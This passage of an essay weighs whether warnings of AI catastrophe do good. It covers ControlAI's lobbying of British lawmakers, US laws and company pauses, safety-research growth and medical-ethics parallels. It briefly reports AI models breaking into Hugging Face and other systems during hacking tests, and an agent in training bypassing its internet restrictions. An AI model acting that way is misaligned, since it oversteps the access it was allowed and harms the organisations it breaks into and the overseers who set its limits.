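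If this approach works better than warnings of extinction, someone with a free afternoon may have a stronger reason to write about chatbots and children than about extinction. That would do little to support the inefficacy argument, because the objection is only that another message would do more good.

### Is a small minority enough?

These studies mostly report averages, so they show a good deal about how the typical reader responds but almost nothing about how many readers change their lives. Suppose ten million people read a warning and one in 10,000 joins a campaign as a result. That would produce 1,000 new campaigners, more than three times the lower estimate for the London march. But if Johanna's groups were equal in size, each had 300 people, and a group that size would have only about a 3% chance of including one such reader.

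Some people do respond. Trippenbach and colleagues remark in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved the whole AI safety community, themselves included, to act. They suggest that its members are unusual in this respect, and give this as a reason to expect the warnings to fail with the general public. The community's response is also evidence that such warnings have recruited people who work on the problem, although nobody has counted how many others read the same warnings and did nothing.

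A small group can also affect which issues other people think are important. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial in which 2,573 British adults each read a news article about a disruptive climate protest, while 649 read nothing. The readers saw the environment as a more important issue than the non-readers did. They answered straight after reading, so the effect may not have lasted, and most of them had probably heard about climate change for decades. AI protests would need news coverage to have the same effect. Writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of Social Change Lab described resistance to AI as "disparate and localized" and said it had yet to become a movement.

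Whether a minority is enough depends on what it has to do. A thousand committed people can organise protests, brief lawmakers or take up safety research. But they can't win a general election, and politicians who follow the polls will go on treating AI as a minor issue until many more voters rank it highly. So a weak average effect is a much more serious problem for a plan that relies on votes than for one that relies on a small committed group.

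The chance that a warning will recruit anyone depends on the audience. Of the 89 people surveyed at the Harvard event, 93% agreed beforehand that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, and only 16 had heard little or nothing about the arguments. Most of the likely recruits there had probably heard the warning already.

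## Have warnings of AI catastrophe changed laws, companies or research?

A small group can also take its warning directly to people in power rather than to voters. ControlAI, a campaign group, has done this in Britain since late 2024. Its staff meet politicians one at a time, explain why they think superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and ask them to sign a statement. (Superintelligent AI would far surpass people at almost every intellectual task.) Signatories agree that such systems would compromise national and global security, and call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

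By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed and ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, according to a comparison of British campaigns that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. About three staff did the work, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Just under half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters went on to sign. This rate is close to the 50% chance of getting lawmakers' attention in the earlier example of a scientist who briefs them.

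Few of these politicians would have signed such a statement unprompted. When the campaign began, Ted Lieu, a US congressman, was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in a progress report (Andrea 2026) that staff often met lawmakers who had never heard of the danger. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who ignore the invitation, so the success rate might fall if ControlAI tried to brief everyone. Still, there is good evidence that the briefings produced the signatures. It is less clear how much the signatures matter, since signing doesn't oblige anyone to vote for anything.

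### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

The comparison ranks ControlAI among the fastest and cheapest campaigns of its kind in recent British politics. It covers eight others, and these three are the most useful:

| Campaign | What it wanted | Supporters at Westminster | Time taken | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 70 |
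| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |

The table counts 93 supporters for ControlAI. It excludes another 32 in devolved legislatures, because the other three totals leave those legislatures out. On these figures, ControlAI gained supporters faster than Zero Hour but more slowly than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, and only about half of its Westminster supporters were MPs. But ControlAI's subject was new to nearly everyone it met. The People's Pledge had an easier start, because most voters already wanted a referendum and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. MPs could support the Big Ask just by adding their names to a motion.

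The two writers disclose an interest in the result. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and was founded with help from some ControlAI staff. ControlAI commented on their draft, and they recommend giving it more money. A bigger problem is that they measure sign-ups rather than changes in law. The Big Ask was followed by the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI has not yet changed any law.

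The comparison also gives a rare figure for what ordinary people can achieve. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which won an estimated five to ten signatures. If an email takes two minutes, the subscribers spent about 330 hours, or 33 to 67 hours per signature. Three full-time staff would have worked about 7,000 hours in 16 months, or roughly 60 hours for each of the other signatures. These sums leave out the time it took to recruit the subscribers, and the estimate of five to ten is uncertain. Even so, people who could never get a meeting with a lawmaker may win about as many signatures per hour by writing as staff do by briefing.

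Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. This doesn't prove undue influence, since ministers are supposed to meet companies, but the difference in access matters because ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would ban developing AI that could seriously damage Britain's security by neutralising or getting round human authorities. It would also restrict the precursors of such systems, create criminal offences that could lead to prison, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including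 15 former ministers, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

The government refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI but left room for narrower measures against national security risks, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and these seldom become law unless ministers support them and find time for them. Its next debate was due on 13 November, but it was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

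Ministers also rejected a "kill switch" amendment, proposed by Sobel in March, that would have let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays the BBC, the reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it stayed available elsewhere. This is the inefficacy argument applied to a country. Britain, like a household, cannot shield itself from other countries' AI, but it can press other governments to act, which is why the bill includes a duty to seek a treaty.

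Burnham has since moved somewhat closer to the campaigners. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which systems might improve themselves with little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI. His plan calls for independent checks and quick reporting of incidents, but not a ban on superintelligence.

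Other people's warnings seem to have reached Andy Burnham more directly than ControlAI's. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before, and asked the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to publish its briefing letter to him. The institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

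Earlier warnings contributed to the institute's creation. Britain founded it in 2023 out of a taskforce that the government had announced that April, a month before the extinction statement. The statement can't have caused the taskforce, but researchers and company heads were already warning ministers in private and in public. Without those warnings, Britain might well have spent the money only on using AI, and Burnham would have had no experts of his own to ask.

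### Laws and promises in the United States

American states have gone further than Britain, and the link with the warnings is easiest to trace in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against mass harm and be able to shut the models down. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, then wrote the narrower Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

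The Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The Act's findings mention biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, but not extinction. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

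California would probably have regulated AI in some way without any warnings of catastrophe, since it also has laws on deepfakes and chatbots. But this Act is concerned with mass casualties from AI, which have not yet happened, so lawmakers could only have learned of the danger from people who predicted it. The evidence that warnings influenced the Act is therefore fairly strong, but nobody knows how much safer it makes anyone. It requires companies to disclose information but doesn't stop them from building any particular model. Drinking-water reports led suppliers to break fewer standards, but those suppliers knew what counted as clean water, and there is no agreed standard for a safe AI system.

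Federal policy has been less stable. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, who built on them in an executive order that autumn. Apple joined in July 2024, and the White House (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

Seventeen months later, in June 2026, Trump brought part of it back with an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government see powerful models before release. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft allowed 90 days for this, and the final version cut it to 30 after the industry objected. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had called off a signing ceremony for the earlier draft because he didn't want anything to "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

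On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, but no court can enforce it. Earlier that month Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, so the accord was a change of tone. The 2023 commitments had also seemed a breakthrough, but the executive order that built on them lasted 15 months.

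In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A person who broke the ban could get 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its right to exist, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. ControlAI had advised on the bill, and opponents used that connection against it. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, supports ControlAI.

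The bill had no realistic chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, after midterm elections that showed voters were "unhappy about AI", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump can still veto what they pass. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* supports that check, and argues that a president with broad power to shut down AI models could use it against companies whose models produce content he dislikes. A catastrophe warning does little to answer this objection, because a president could misuse that power even if the danger were real.

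### What the companies have done

Company heads were among the first to warn the public, and Amodei has gone furthest in making changes himself. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title resembles that of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter by AI company staff. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States work with China on safety. Anthropic took the first of these steps without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and the White House accord recommended something similar.

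Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed laws that would require risk assessments before training, independent tests and a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

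OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a wider pause after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions.

These are real costs for competing companies, and few people would have predicted them a year earlier. But Anthropic had already weakened its 2023 safety policy, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under the February 2026 version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

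Amodei believed in the danger throughout. He writes that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, and he signed the extinction statement in 2023. A company that drops its pledge under a chief executive who already believes in the danger needs assurance that its rivals will slow down too, not another warning about extinction. Private agreements may not provide that assurance, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break competition law. By November lawyers were publishing advice on the problem, including *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). So warnings that lead to rules binding every company could do more than warnings that persuade one more executive.

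We can't easily tell what the companies would have done without the warnings. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, and a firm that delays a model for six weeks may have needed the time anyway. Critics also suspect the motive behind the warnings. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) accuses Amodei of wanting rules that would let groups with ties to Anthropic oversee its rivals. Anthropic would have to follow the same rules, and a self-interested warning can still be true, but the suspicion makes such warnings less likely to work. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside his own company. Others think he asks for too little. Casar wants a ban, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to lead on safety Anthropic also draws other companies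 into the race for superintelligence.

### Safety research

A warning might also help by persuading researchers to work on the problem. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety in 2025, compared with 400 in 2022. The number of technical researchers grew from 300 to 600, or about 26% a year, while the number of people in policy, campaigning and other non-technical work grew from 100 to 500, or about 71% a year. The counts are rough, because McAleese had to decide which organisations belong to the field and guess the size of some.

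The number of AI safety papers was rising well before the extinction statement. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that it roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, though safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. Any jump after 2023 also coincides with the boom that followed ChatGPT, which drew people and money into every branch of AI. If safety research merely grew as fast as the rest of the field, the warnings may have added little. The steep rise in policy work is a better sign that they had an effect, because demand for government advisers on catastrophic risk depended on governments taking the risk seriously.

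Modest public funding has followed the warnings. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute's alignment project would give out up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). The British Budget of November 2026 added £500 million, but that covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as tests of AI models. The institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

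Companies have both expanded and cut safety research. Five weeks after Altman and Ilya Sutskever signed the extinction statement, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led it, left.

The best evidence that warnings influenced individual researchers is still their own accounts, as it is for the campaigners who credit early warnings with bringing them into the field. People can misremember their reasons. But although no one can plausibly credit a treaty to a single warning, one warning could plausibly have led one more person into research.

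### Did incidents do the work?

Much of this happened in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Perhaps these incidents moved lawmakers and companies, and the years of warnings made no difference.

A good deal of evidence supports this. Sanders's office gave the incidents as the reason for his bill. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, attributes lawmakers' growing concern particularly to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's pauses were a response to what its own agents had done. British ministers changed their tone as well. On 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the breach, a minister answering a question about AI legislation talked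 mostly about growth and a bill to promote it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 7 September the AI minister gave Parliament a statement on the incidents and the government's response (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Britain also got a new prime minister that summer, which may explain part of the change.

Burnham's speech in November also followed an incident, a cyberattack that had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet identified the attackers.

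According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote in January that talk of AI doom, often in exaggerated language, had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that attention had since shifted to AI's opportunities. He thought the danger was closer than it had been in 2023. If he was right, warnings alone were not enough to keep politicians interested as the danger grew.

But the incidents don't explain what lawmakers proposed. A peer in the January debate asked the government to prevent superintelligence on British soil and to seek an international agreement against it. Sobel's bill has the same two aims. Sobel had tabled his kill-switch amendment in March, four months before the breach. ControlAI was inviting MPs on its website to take up its bill when the site listed just over 100 supporters, so a version of the bill probably existed by the spring. The breach gave Sobel a reason to introduce it in September.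 In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon observed this pattern, in which a crisis makes politicians look for something to do and they tend to pick a proposal somebody has already prepared.

The warnings also affected how people interpreted the incidents. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models got online because the company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about internet access. Someone who had never heard of loss of control might have seen a badly configured test and asked for better computer security. Much of the British government's response focused on security, including a bill that will make essential services report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. Sanders and Sobel saw the same events as early signs of AI that nobody could stop.

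That interpretation could be wrong. The models broke into computers while doing tasks that people had set them, and they did not try to seize power. If warnings lead politicians to read too much into an incident, they may pass a bad law in a hurry, and the harm from that law counts against the warnings.

An incident doesn't always get attention by itself, either. Luciana Berger, a peer who campaigns with ControlAI, said in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) that she could hardly believe how far she had to scroll through the news to find reports of the OpenAI attack. Companies' old promises were useful here, because several had said they would halt development if their systems became hard to operate safely, and Sanders's office could accuse them of breaking their word.

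So the ban bills probably needed both the warnings and the breach. Neither ban has become law, and the British measures with government support are mostly ones that a breach might have prompted without the warnings. California's legislature, by contrast, acted on predicted dangers ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone.

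## Is there a reason to warn when nothing can be prevented?

If warnings of AI catastrophe had no effect on lawmakers, companies or researchers, and households could do nothing to protect themselves, the warnings would prevent nothing. Sommer saw no point in warning people of an unstoppable asteroid, but doctors face a similar choice when a patient is dying of an incurable illness, and there is evidence about what happens when they tell the patient.

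### Time to prepare

Holly Prigerson of Weill Cornell Medicine and her colleagues followed 590 people with advanced cancer until they died, half of them in less than five and a half months. Of the 590, 71% wanted to know how long they had left, but fewer than 18% recalled an oncologist telling them. Those who recalled being told had a more realistic idea of their remaining time, and were more likely to want comfort care and to complete a do-not-resuscitate order, Healio (2015) reported. The researchers found no harm to their emotional well-being or to their relationship with the doctor.

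The study was observational, so oncologists may have been franker with patients who seemed able to bear the news. More studies support the effect on understanding. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, found that patients understood their prognosis better if a doctor had disclosed it in all five studies that measured this, though two of the studies shared some of their patients.

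A dying woman can refuse a last round of chemotherapy, write a will, or visit an estranged brother. If she learned instead that AI would kill everyone, she would have no treatment to refuse and no heirs to name. She could still visit her brother and stop saving for retirement. But she would need to know roughly when it would happen, and nobody who warns of AI catastrophe can give a date that other experts accept.

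Huntington's disease is a closer comparison in one respect, because people can learn about it decades before symptoms start. It is an inherited brain disease that no treatment stops or slows, and a child of someone who has it has a 50% risk of inheriting it. Since 1993, a genetic test has shown who carries the mutation. *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* estimates that only about 17% of British people at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014. The most common reason for taking it, given by 70.5%, was to reduce uncertainty. *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* lists life planning as another important reason, and points out that carriers then face a new uncertainty, because the test doesn't show when symptoms will start or how fast they will get worse.

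Some people may not have known they were at risk, and others may have had trouble reaching a clinic, so low uptake does not prove that people prefer ignorance. But fear of the result also contributes. In a Slovak survey, *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington’s Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, people at risk who had decided against the test feared learning something they could never unlearn, and worried about stigma.

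Healthy people seem even less keen to know. For *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero questioned more than 2,000 people in Germany and Spain. According to Scientific American, 87% did not want to know the date of their own death, and 90% did not want to know when their partner would die or of what. The researchers think people avoid knowing because they expect to regret it. Prigerson's patients already knew they were gravely ill and had decisions to make. A public warning about AI mostly reaches healthy people with no such decisions, so the cancer studies probably overstate how many would welcome it.

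### What certain knowledge would cost

In *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live out their natural lives, but that the Earth and everyone on it will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He asks whether scientists would still search for a cure for cancer and whether couples would still want children. Scheffler thinks that much of what we do matters to us only because we are confident that other people will live after us. He calls their survival the "afterlife", in a non-religious sense. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists activities he expects to lose their value, such as medical research, political reform and protecting the environment, and possibly music, philosophy and the pleasures of food.

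Scheffler expects much the same dismay in a second scenario, in which nobody is killed but people stop having children, so that humanity dies out within a generation or so. This is some reason to think that people are dismayed by the lack of successors, and not only by the violence of the ending.

His claim is a conjecture about how people would feel, and it may be exaggerated, since many people who expect to die soon still enjoy their meals. But if he is even partly right, a dying cancer patient has a consolation that someone who learns of certain extinction does not, because her grandchildren and her work will outlast her. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* makes a related point, that the demoralisation would make sense whatever a person felt about their own death. So the finding that a prognosis did cancer patients no emotional harm is weak evidence of how people would react to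 the news that everyone will die.

A warning could also spare people wasted effort. Suppose a scientist is working on a cure that will take forty years, and humanity has ten. Her work will help nobody, and if she knew, she might spend the time with her children. But if farmers and nurses reasoned the same way, everyone's last ten years would be much worse. A dying patient who quits her job to travel does no such damage, because other people keep the hospitals open.

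Real warnings about AI convey a probability, which reduces both the harm and the good they do. Someone who accepted 5%, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, would have no good reason to empty her pension or give up medical research. Scheffler does not argue for keeping quiet, either. Metapsychology's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his remark that human survival is "not at all inevitable" and that most of us do not fear the threats to it enough. That is a reason to warn while something can still be done, but here we are supposing that nothing can.

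### Genetic findings that nobody can treat

Medical researchers have argued for years about whether to tell study volunteers about bad news that doctors cannot act on. For example, a scientist who sequences a volunteer's genes to study kidney disease may notice a mutation that causes another illness. Morreim (2018), in *The Return of Individual-Specific Research Results from Laboratories*, reviewed the recommendations that American expert groups had made on such findings since 1999. The groups broadly agree that researchers should report a finding if it is valid, important to the person's health, and *actionable*, meaning that something can prevent or ease the disease. They agree much less about the reasons for this standard.

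Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020), in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, base disclosure on the duty to rescue. Their version of the duty resembles the expected-benefit version of the efficacy condition and counts indirect help, but the burden must also be bearable, however great the benefit. On this account, researchers should report a serious, treatable condition because the volunteer can then get treatment. If there is no treatment, the duty gives researchers little reason to report the condition.

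Nix (2026), in *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies*, thinks rescue is the wrong basis even for treatable conditions. He argues that the duty applies only when the rescuer is virtually certain to do good and to impose little burden on anyone, and that brain scans of healthy volunteers fall well short of that. In a test on 1,000 scans, radiologists found all 21 potentially serious lesions but also raised 158 false alarms, so only about 12% of their alarms were right. Some real lesions also need no treatment. In one study of people with a type of brain cyst that causes no symptoms, 93 of 98 had not needed surgery after ten years.

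False alarms are a good reason to be careful, but virtual certainty is too strict a condition. It would excuse the boat owner from spending an hour trying to save a swimmer when she had a 10% chance of success. Nix takes the condition from examples such as the child in the pond, where success happens to be certain, and they don't show that the duty lapses when the odds are worse. The expected-benefit version can already handle false alarms by subtracting the anxiety and needless tests they cause.

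Other writers think a finding can be worth having even if it does not lead to treatment. Schaefer and Savulescu (2018), in *The Right to Know*, argue that volunteers have a right to any finding about themselves that they can understand. Somebody with a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease may want to plan for care, and somebody with a fatal diagnosis can bring forward the projects that matter most. In a survey of 105 volunteers in brain-imaging studies, 97% wanted to hear even about incurable cancers. In *Expanding Neonatal Bloodspot Screening*, some parents wanted to hear about untreatable disorders in their babies because an early diagnosis would save months of going from hospital to hospital. One said that staff who kept quiet would be "withholding information".

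Critics reply first that wanting information does not oblige anyone to provide it. Morreim notes that checking a result and tracing the person can be expensive, and that people who say they want everything may not have thought about what that includes. Second, Bunnik, Janssens and Schermer (2014), in *Personal utility in genomic testing*, accept that a test can be useful to someone in non-medical ways, but only if the result is valid and the person could reasonably use it for something, not just feel that it is useful. Schaefer and Savulescu answer that volunteers are better judges than researchers of what matters in their own lives, though they concede that a study need not report findings if the cost would make the study impossible.

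*A Just Standard* describes a three-tier compromise by Susan Wolf and colleagues. Researchers must report a finding, such as a brain tumour, if reporting it is likely to bring a strong net benefit. They *may* report a serious but untreatable condition if the person would probably think it important. They should not report a finding if doing so is likely to do more harm than good.

Julian Savulescu has co-authored papers on both sides of this debate without contradicting himself, because one paper explains what researchers owe people under a duty of rescue and the other explains what they owe people because the information belongs to those people.

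### Is time to prepare a rescue?

An AI catastrophe harms people by killing or injuring them, and having time to make peace with a brother does not reduce that harm. One could reply that dying unprepared is also a harm, which a warning prevents, and sometimes this is right. A single mother with incurable cancer needs time to find a guardian for her children, and a doctor who hides her prognosis may leave them with nobody. Telling her meets the efficacy condition because it is likely to prevent something serious. The reply is also better than the claim that the fighters in the Warsaw ghetto were bound to succeed in defending their honour, because a warning can easily fail to prepare anyone.

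The chance to prepare gives little reason to warn people of extinction. No orphans would need a guardian, and a warning without a date is hard to plan around. By the standard of Bunnik and colleagues, a forecast of extinction is weak because experts dispute its accuracy and people have few uses for it. Any remaining benefit must outweigh the anxiety that warnings cause and the loss that Scheffler describes.

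So the value of preparation seldom creates a rescue duty to warn of AI catastrophe. At most it supports an imperfect duty to help. A scientist whose friend asks whether to start a thirty-year career plan should tell him honestly what she expects, but she does not have to tell strangers who haven't asked.

### Duties that do not depend on helping

Lying to someone about a danger can be wrong even if the truth would not save them. A company that assures the public its systems are safe, while its researchers privately think those systems might kill everyone, deceives people whether or not they could do anything about the danger. Silence can also mislead. Schaefer and Savulescu cite an interview study in which people who heard nothing about their genetic results took it as a sign of good health. People may reason the same way about a company that publishes regular safety reports but leaves out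 the worst finding.

A duty not to deceive does not require an outside scientist to volunteer a warning. The public is not relying on her to report, so her silence misleads almost nobody. She must still answer truthfully if a journalist asks, and she must not exaggerate her certainty to get attention.

A right to know would be more demanding. The arguments for one in medicine only partly carry over to AI. Schaefer and Savulescu argue from privacy that people should control information about themselves, but the chance of an AI catastrophe is not information about any particular person. Their argument from autonomy fits better. People need an accurate picture of their circumstances to run their own lives, and someone who withholds it makes a decision that should have been theirs. This counts mainly against those who hold information back, so it applies more to the company, which may be the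 only one with the test results, than to the scientist, whose general arguments are already widely available in books.

Relationships matter in the medical debate too. According to one theory that Morreim discusses, volunteers who give researchers access to their bodies and records entrust them with part of their welfare, and the researchers owe them something in return. Most people have entrusted nothing to an AI company or to a scientist who writes about one. But the company, unlike the scientist, exposes them to the danger without asking.

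Suppose a tank bursts at a chemical factory, and a cloud of lethal gas will reach a nearby town within the hour. Nobody can outrun it or shelter from it. The factory's owner and a chemist driving past both know this. They have equal reason to call the local radio station, because people might use the hour to call their children. But the owner also has another reason, because the people in the town are going to die as a result of what he did. They have a claim on him to admit it and to hear what they think of him. He would wrong them by leaving without telling them, even if his call would only frighten them. If the chemist stays silent because she thinks an hour of terror is worse than an hour of ignorance, she may be mistaken, but it is hard to say that she has wronged anybody.

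This duty to answer for a risk comes from having imposed it, so it applies even when fulfilling it prevents no harm. The usual duty to warn can't take its place. The National Academies' *Returning Individual Research Results to Participants* (2018) describes that duty as owed to a person who is "unwittingly about to enter a high danger" that they would probably not choose. It covers strangers, but it doesn't bind the chemist, because a person about to enter a danger can still turn back and the people in the town can't.

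Another difference is that the factory owner's tank has already burst, while the company can still stop building the hazard. Its managers may believe that a rival would build the same system anyway, but they still owe people an explanation for taking part, and the people at risk are entitled to object. Objecting can matter to a person even if the company ignores the objection, just as residents who would lose a vote on a chemical plant are still wronged if nobody lets them vote.

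An employee of the company is an intermediate case. She has less control over the danger than her managers, but she may still have a duty to speak under Davis's complicity theory.

### A right not to know

Anyone who claims that people have a right to know must account for the many people who would rather not know. Some philosophers find a right not to know incoherent. Its defenders usually appeal to autonomy, and critics object that nobody can govern their own life well in ignorance of the facts. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, answers that someone can choose not to hear a genetic result and still direct her own life. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, conclude that autonomy supports neither an unlimited right to ignorance nor a complete rejection of one. *The Right to Know and the Right Not to Know Revisited* bases both rights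 on the same interest in developing as the person one wants to be, which some people pursue by managing risks early and others by dealing with problems as they arise.

A doctor can respect both patients who want to know their prognosis and those who don't by asking first. Doctors don't always manage this, but they seem to err on the side of silence. *Life expectancy discussions in a multisite sample of Australian medical oncology outpatients* cites a study in which 47% of the patients who wanted to know their life expectancy were never told, while 4% received information they didn't want. A newspaper can't ask first, because anyone who sees the headline has already been warned, and asking people whether they would like to know if humanity is doomed would itself suggest that it is.

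This limits how people should warn, but one person's wish not to know can't justify keeping a danger out of the news, because everyone else would lose the chance to discuss it or object to whoever caused it. A right not to know makes most sense for facts about one person, such as a gene she carries, which a doctor can withhold from her without withholding them from anyone else. For a danger that everybody shares, the most she can reasonably ask is to be able to skip the news about it. Scientists can help by not pressing the subject on people who have said they don't want to hear it, and by keeping it away from small children.

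### Is a useless warning cruel?

Schaefer and Savulescu respond to the worry that it is cruel to give people terrible news they can't act on. They say that people who learned of a predisposition to Huntington's disease or breast cancer suffered at first but later returned to normal levels of anxiety. Those people had chosen to take part, though, and usually had a counsellor on hand, while readers of a newspaper column about extinction are offered no counselling. BMJ Best Practice warns that inappropriate testing for Huntington's disease may lead to severe emotional reactions or suicide, and advises sending people to specialist centres for that reason.

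People may also misunderstand the news and suffer more than the facts justify. Schaefer and Savulescu would withhold an untreatable finding if there were good evidence that people would be worse informed after hearing it. Their example is a gene that doubles the risk of a rare disease from 0.5% to 1%. If people noticed only the word "doubled" and concluded that they would probably fall ill, they would have formed a false belief from a true statement. A reader could make a similar mistake by taking "AI could cause human extinction" to mean that extinction is probable. An honest warner should therefore give a rough probability and acknowledge how far other experts disagree with it.

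The objection that a warning would be cruel is strongest against the outside scientist. If she were sure that a warning could prevent nothing, and nobody had asked her, she would have no duty to publish one, and it might well be better not to. The company can't as easily excuse its silence this way, because it endangered the people it is deciding whether to tell, and it has an interest in their not finding out.

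People can also easily be wrong about whether anything can be done. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia* at launch. After a meeting at which the shuttle was wrongly judged safe to land, NASA's head of mission operations, Jon Harpold, discussed a hypothetical case with a colleague, Wayne Hale. Harpold said that nobody could repair the heat shield if it was damaged, and asked whether the crew wouldn't prefer to have a happy flight and die unexpectedly. He thought it was "probably better not to know", according to MPR News' *If space shuttle is doomed, do you tell the crew?* (2013). All seven astronauts died on the way home. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that managers had assumed nothing could be done, and described a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew.
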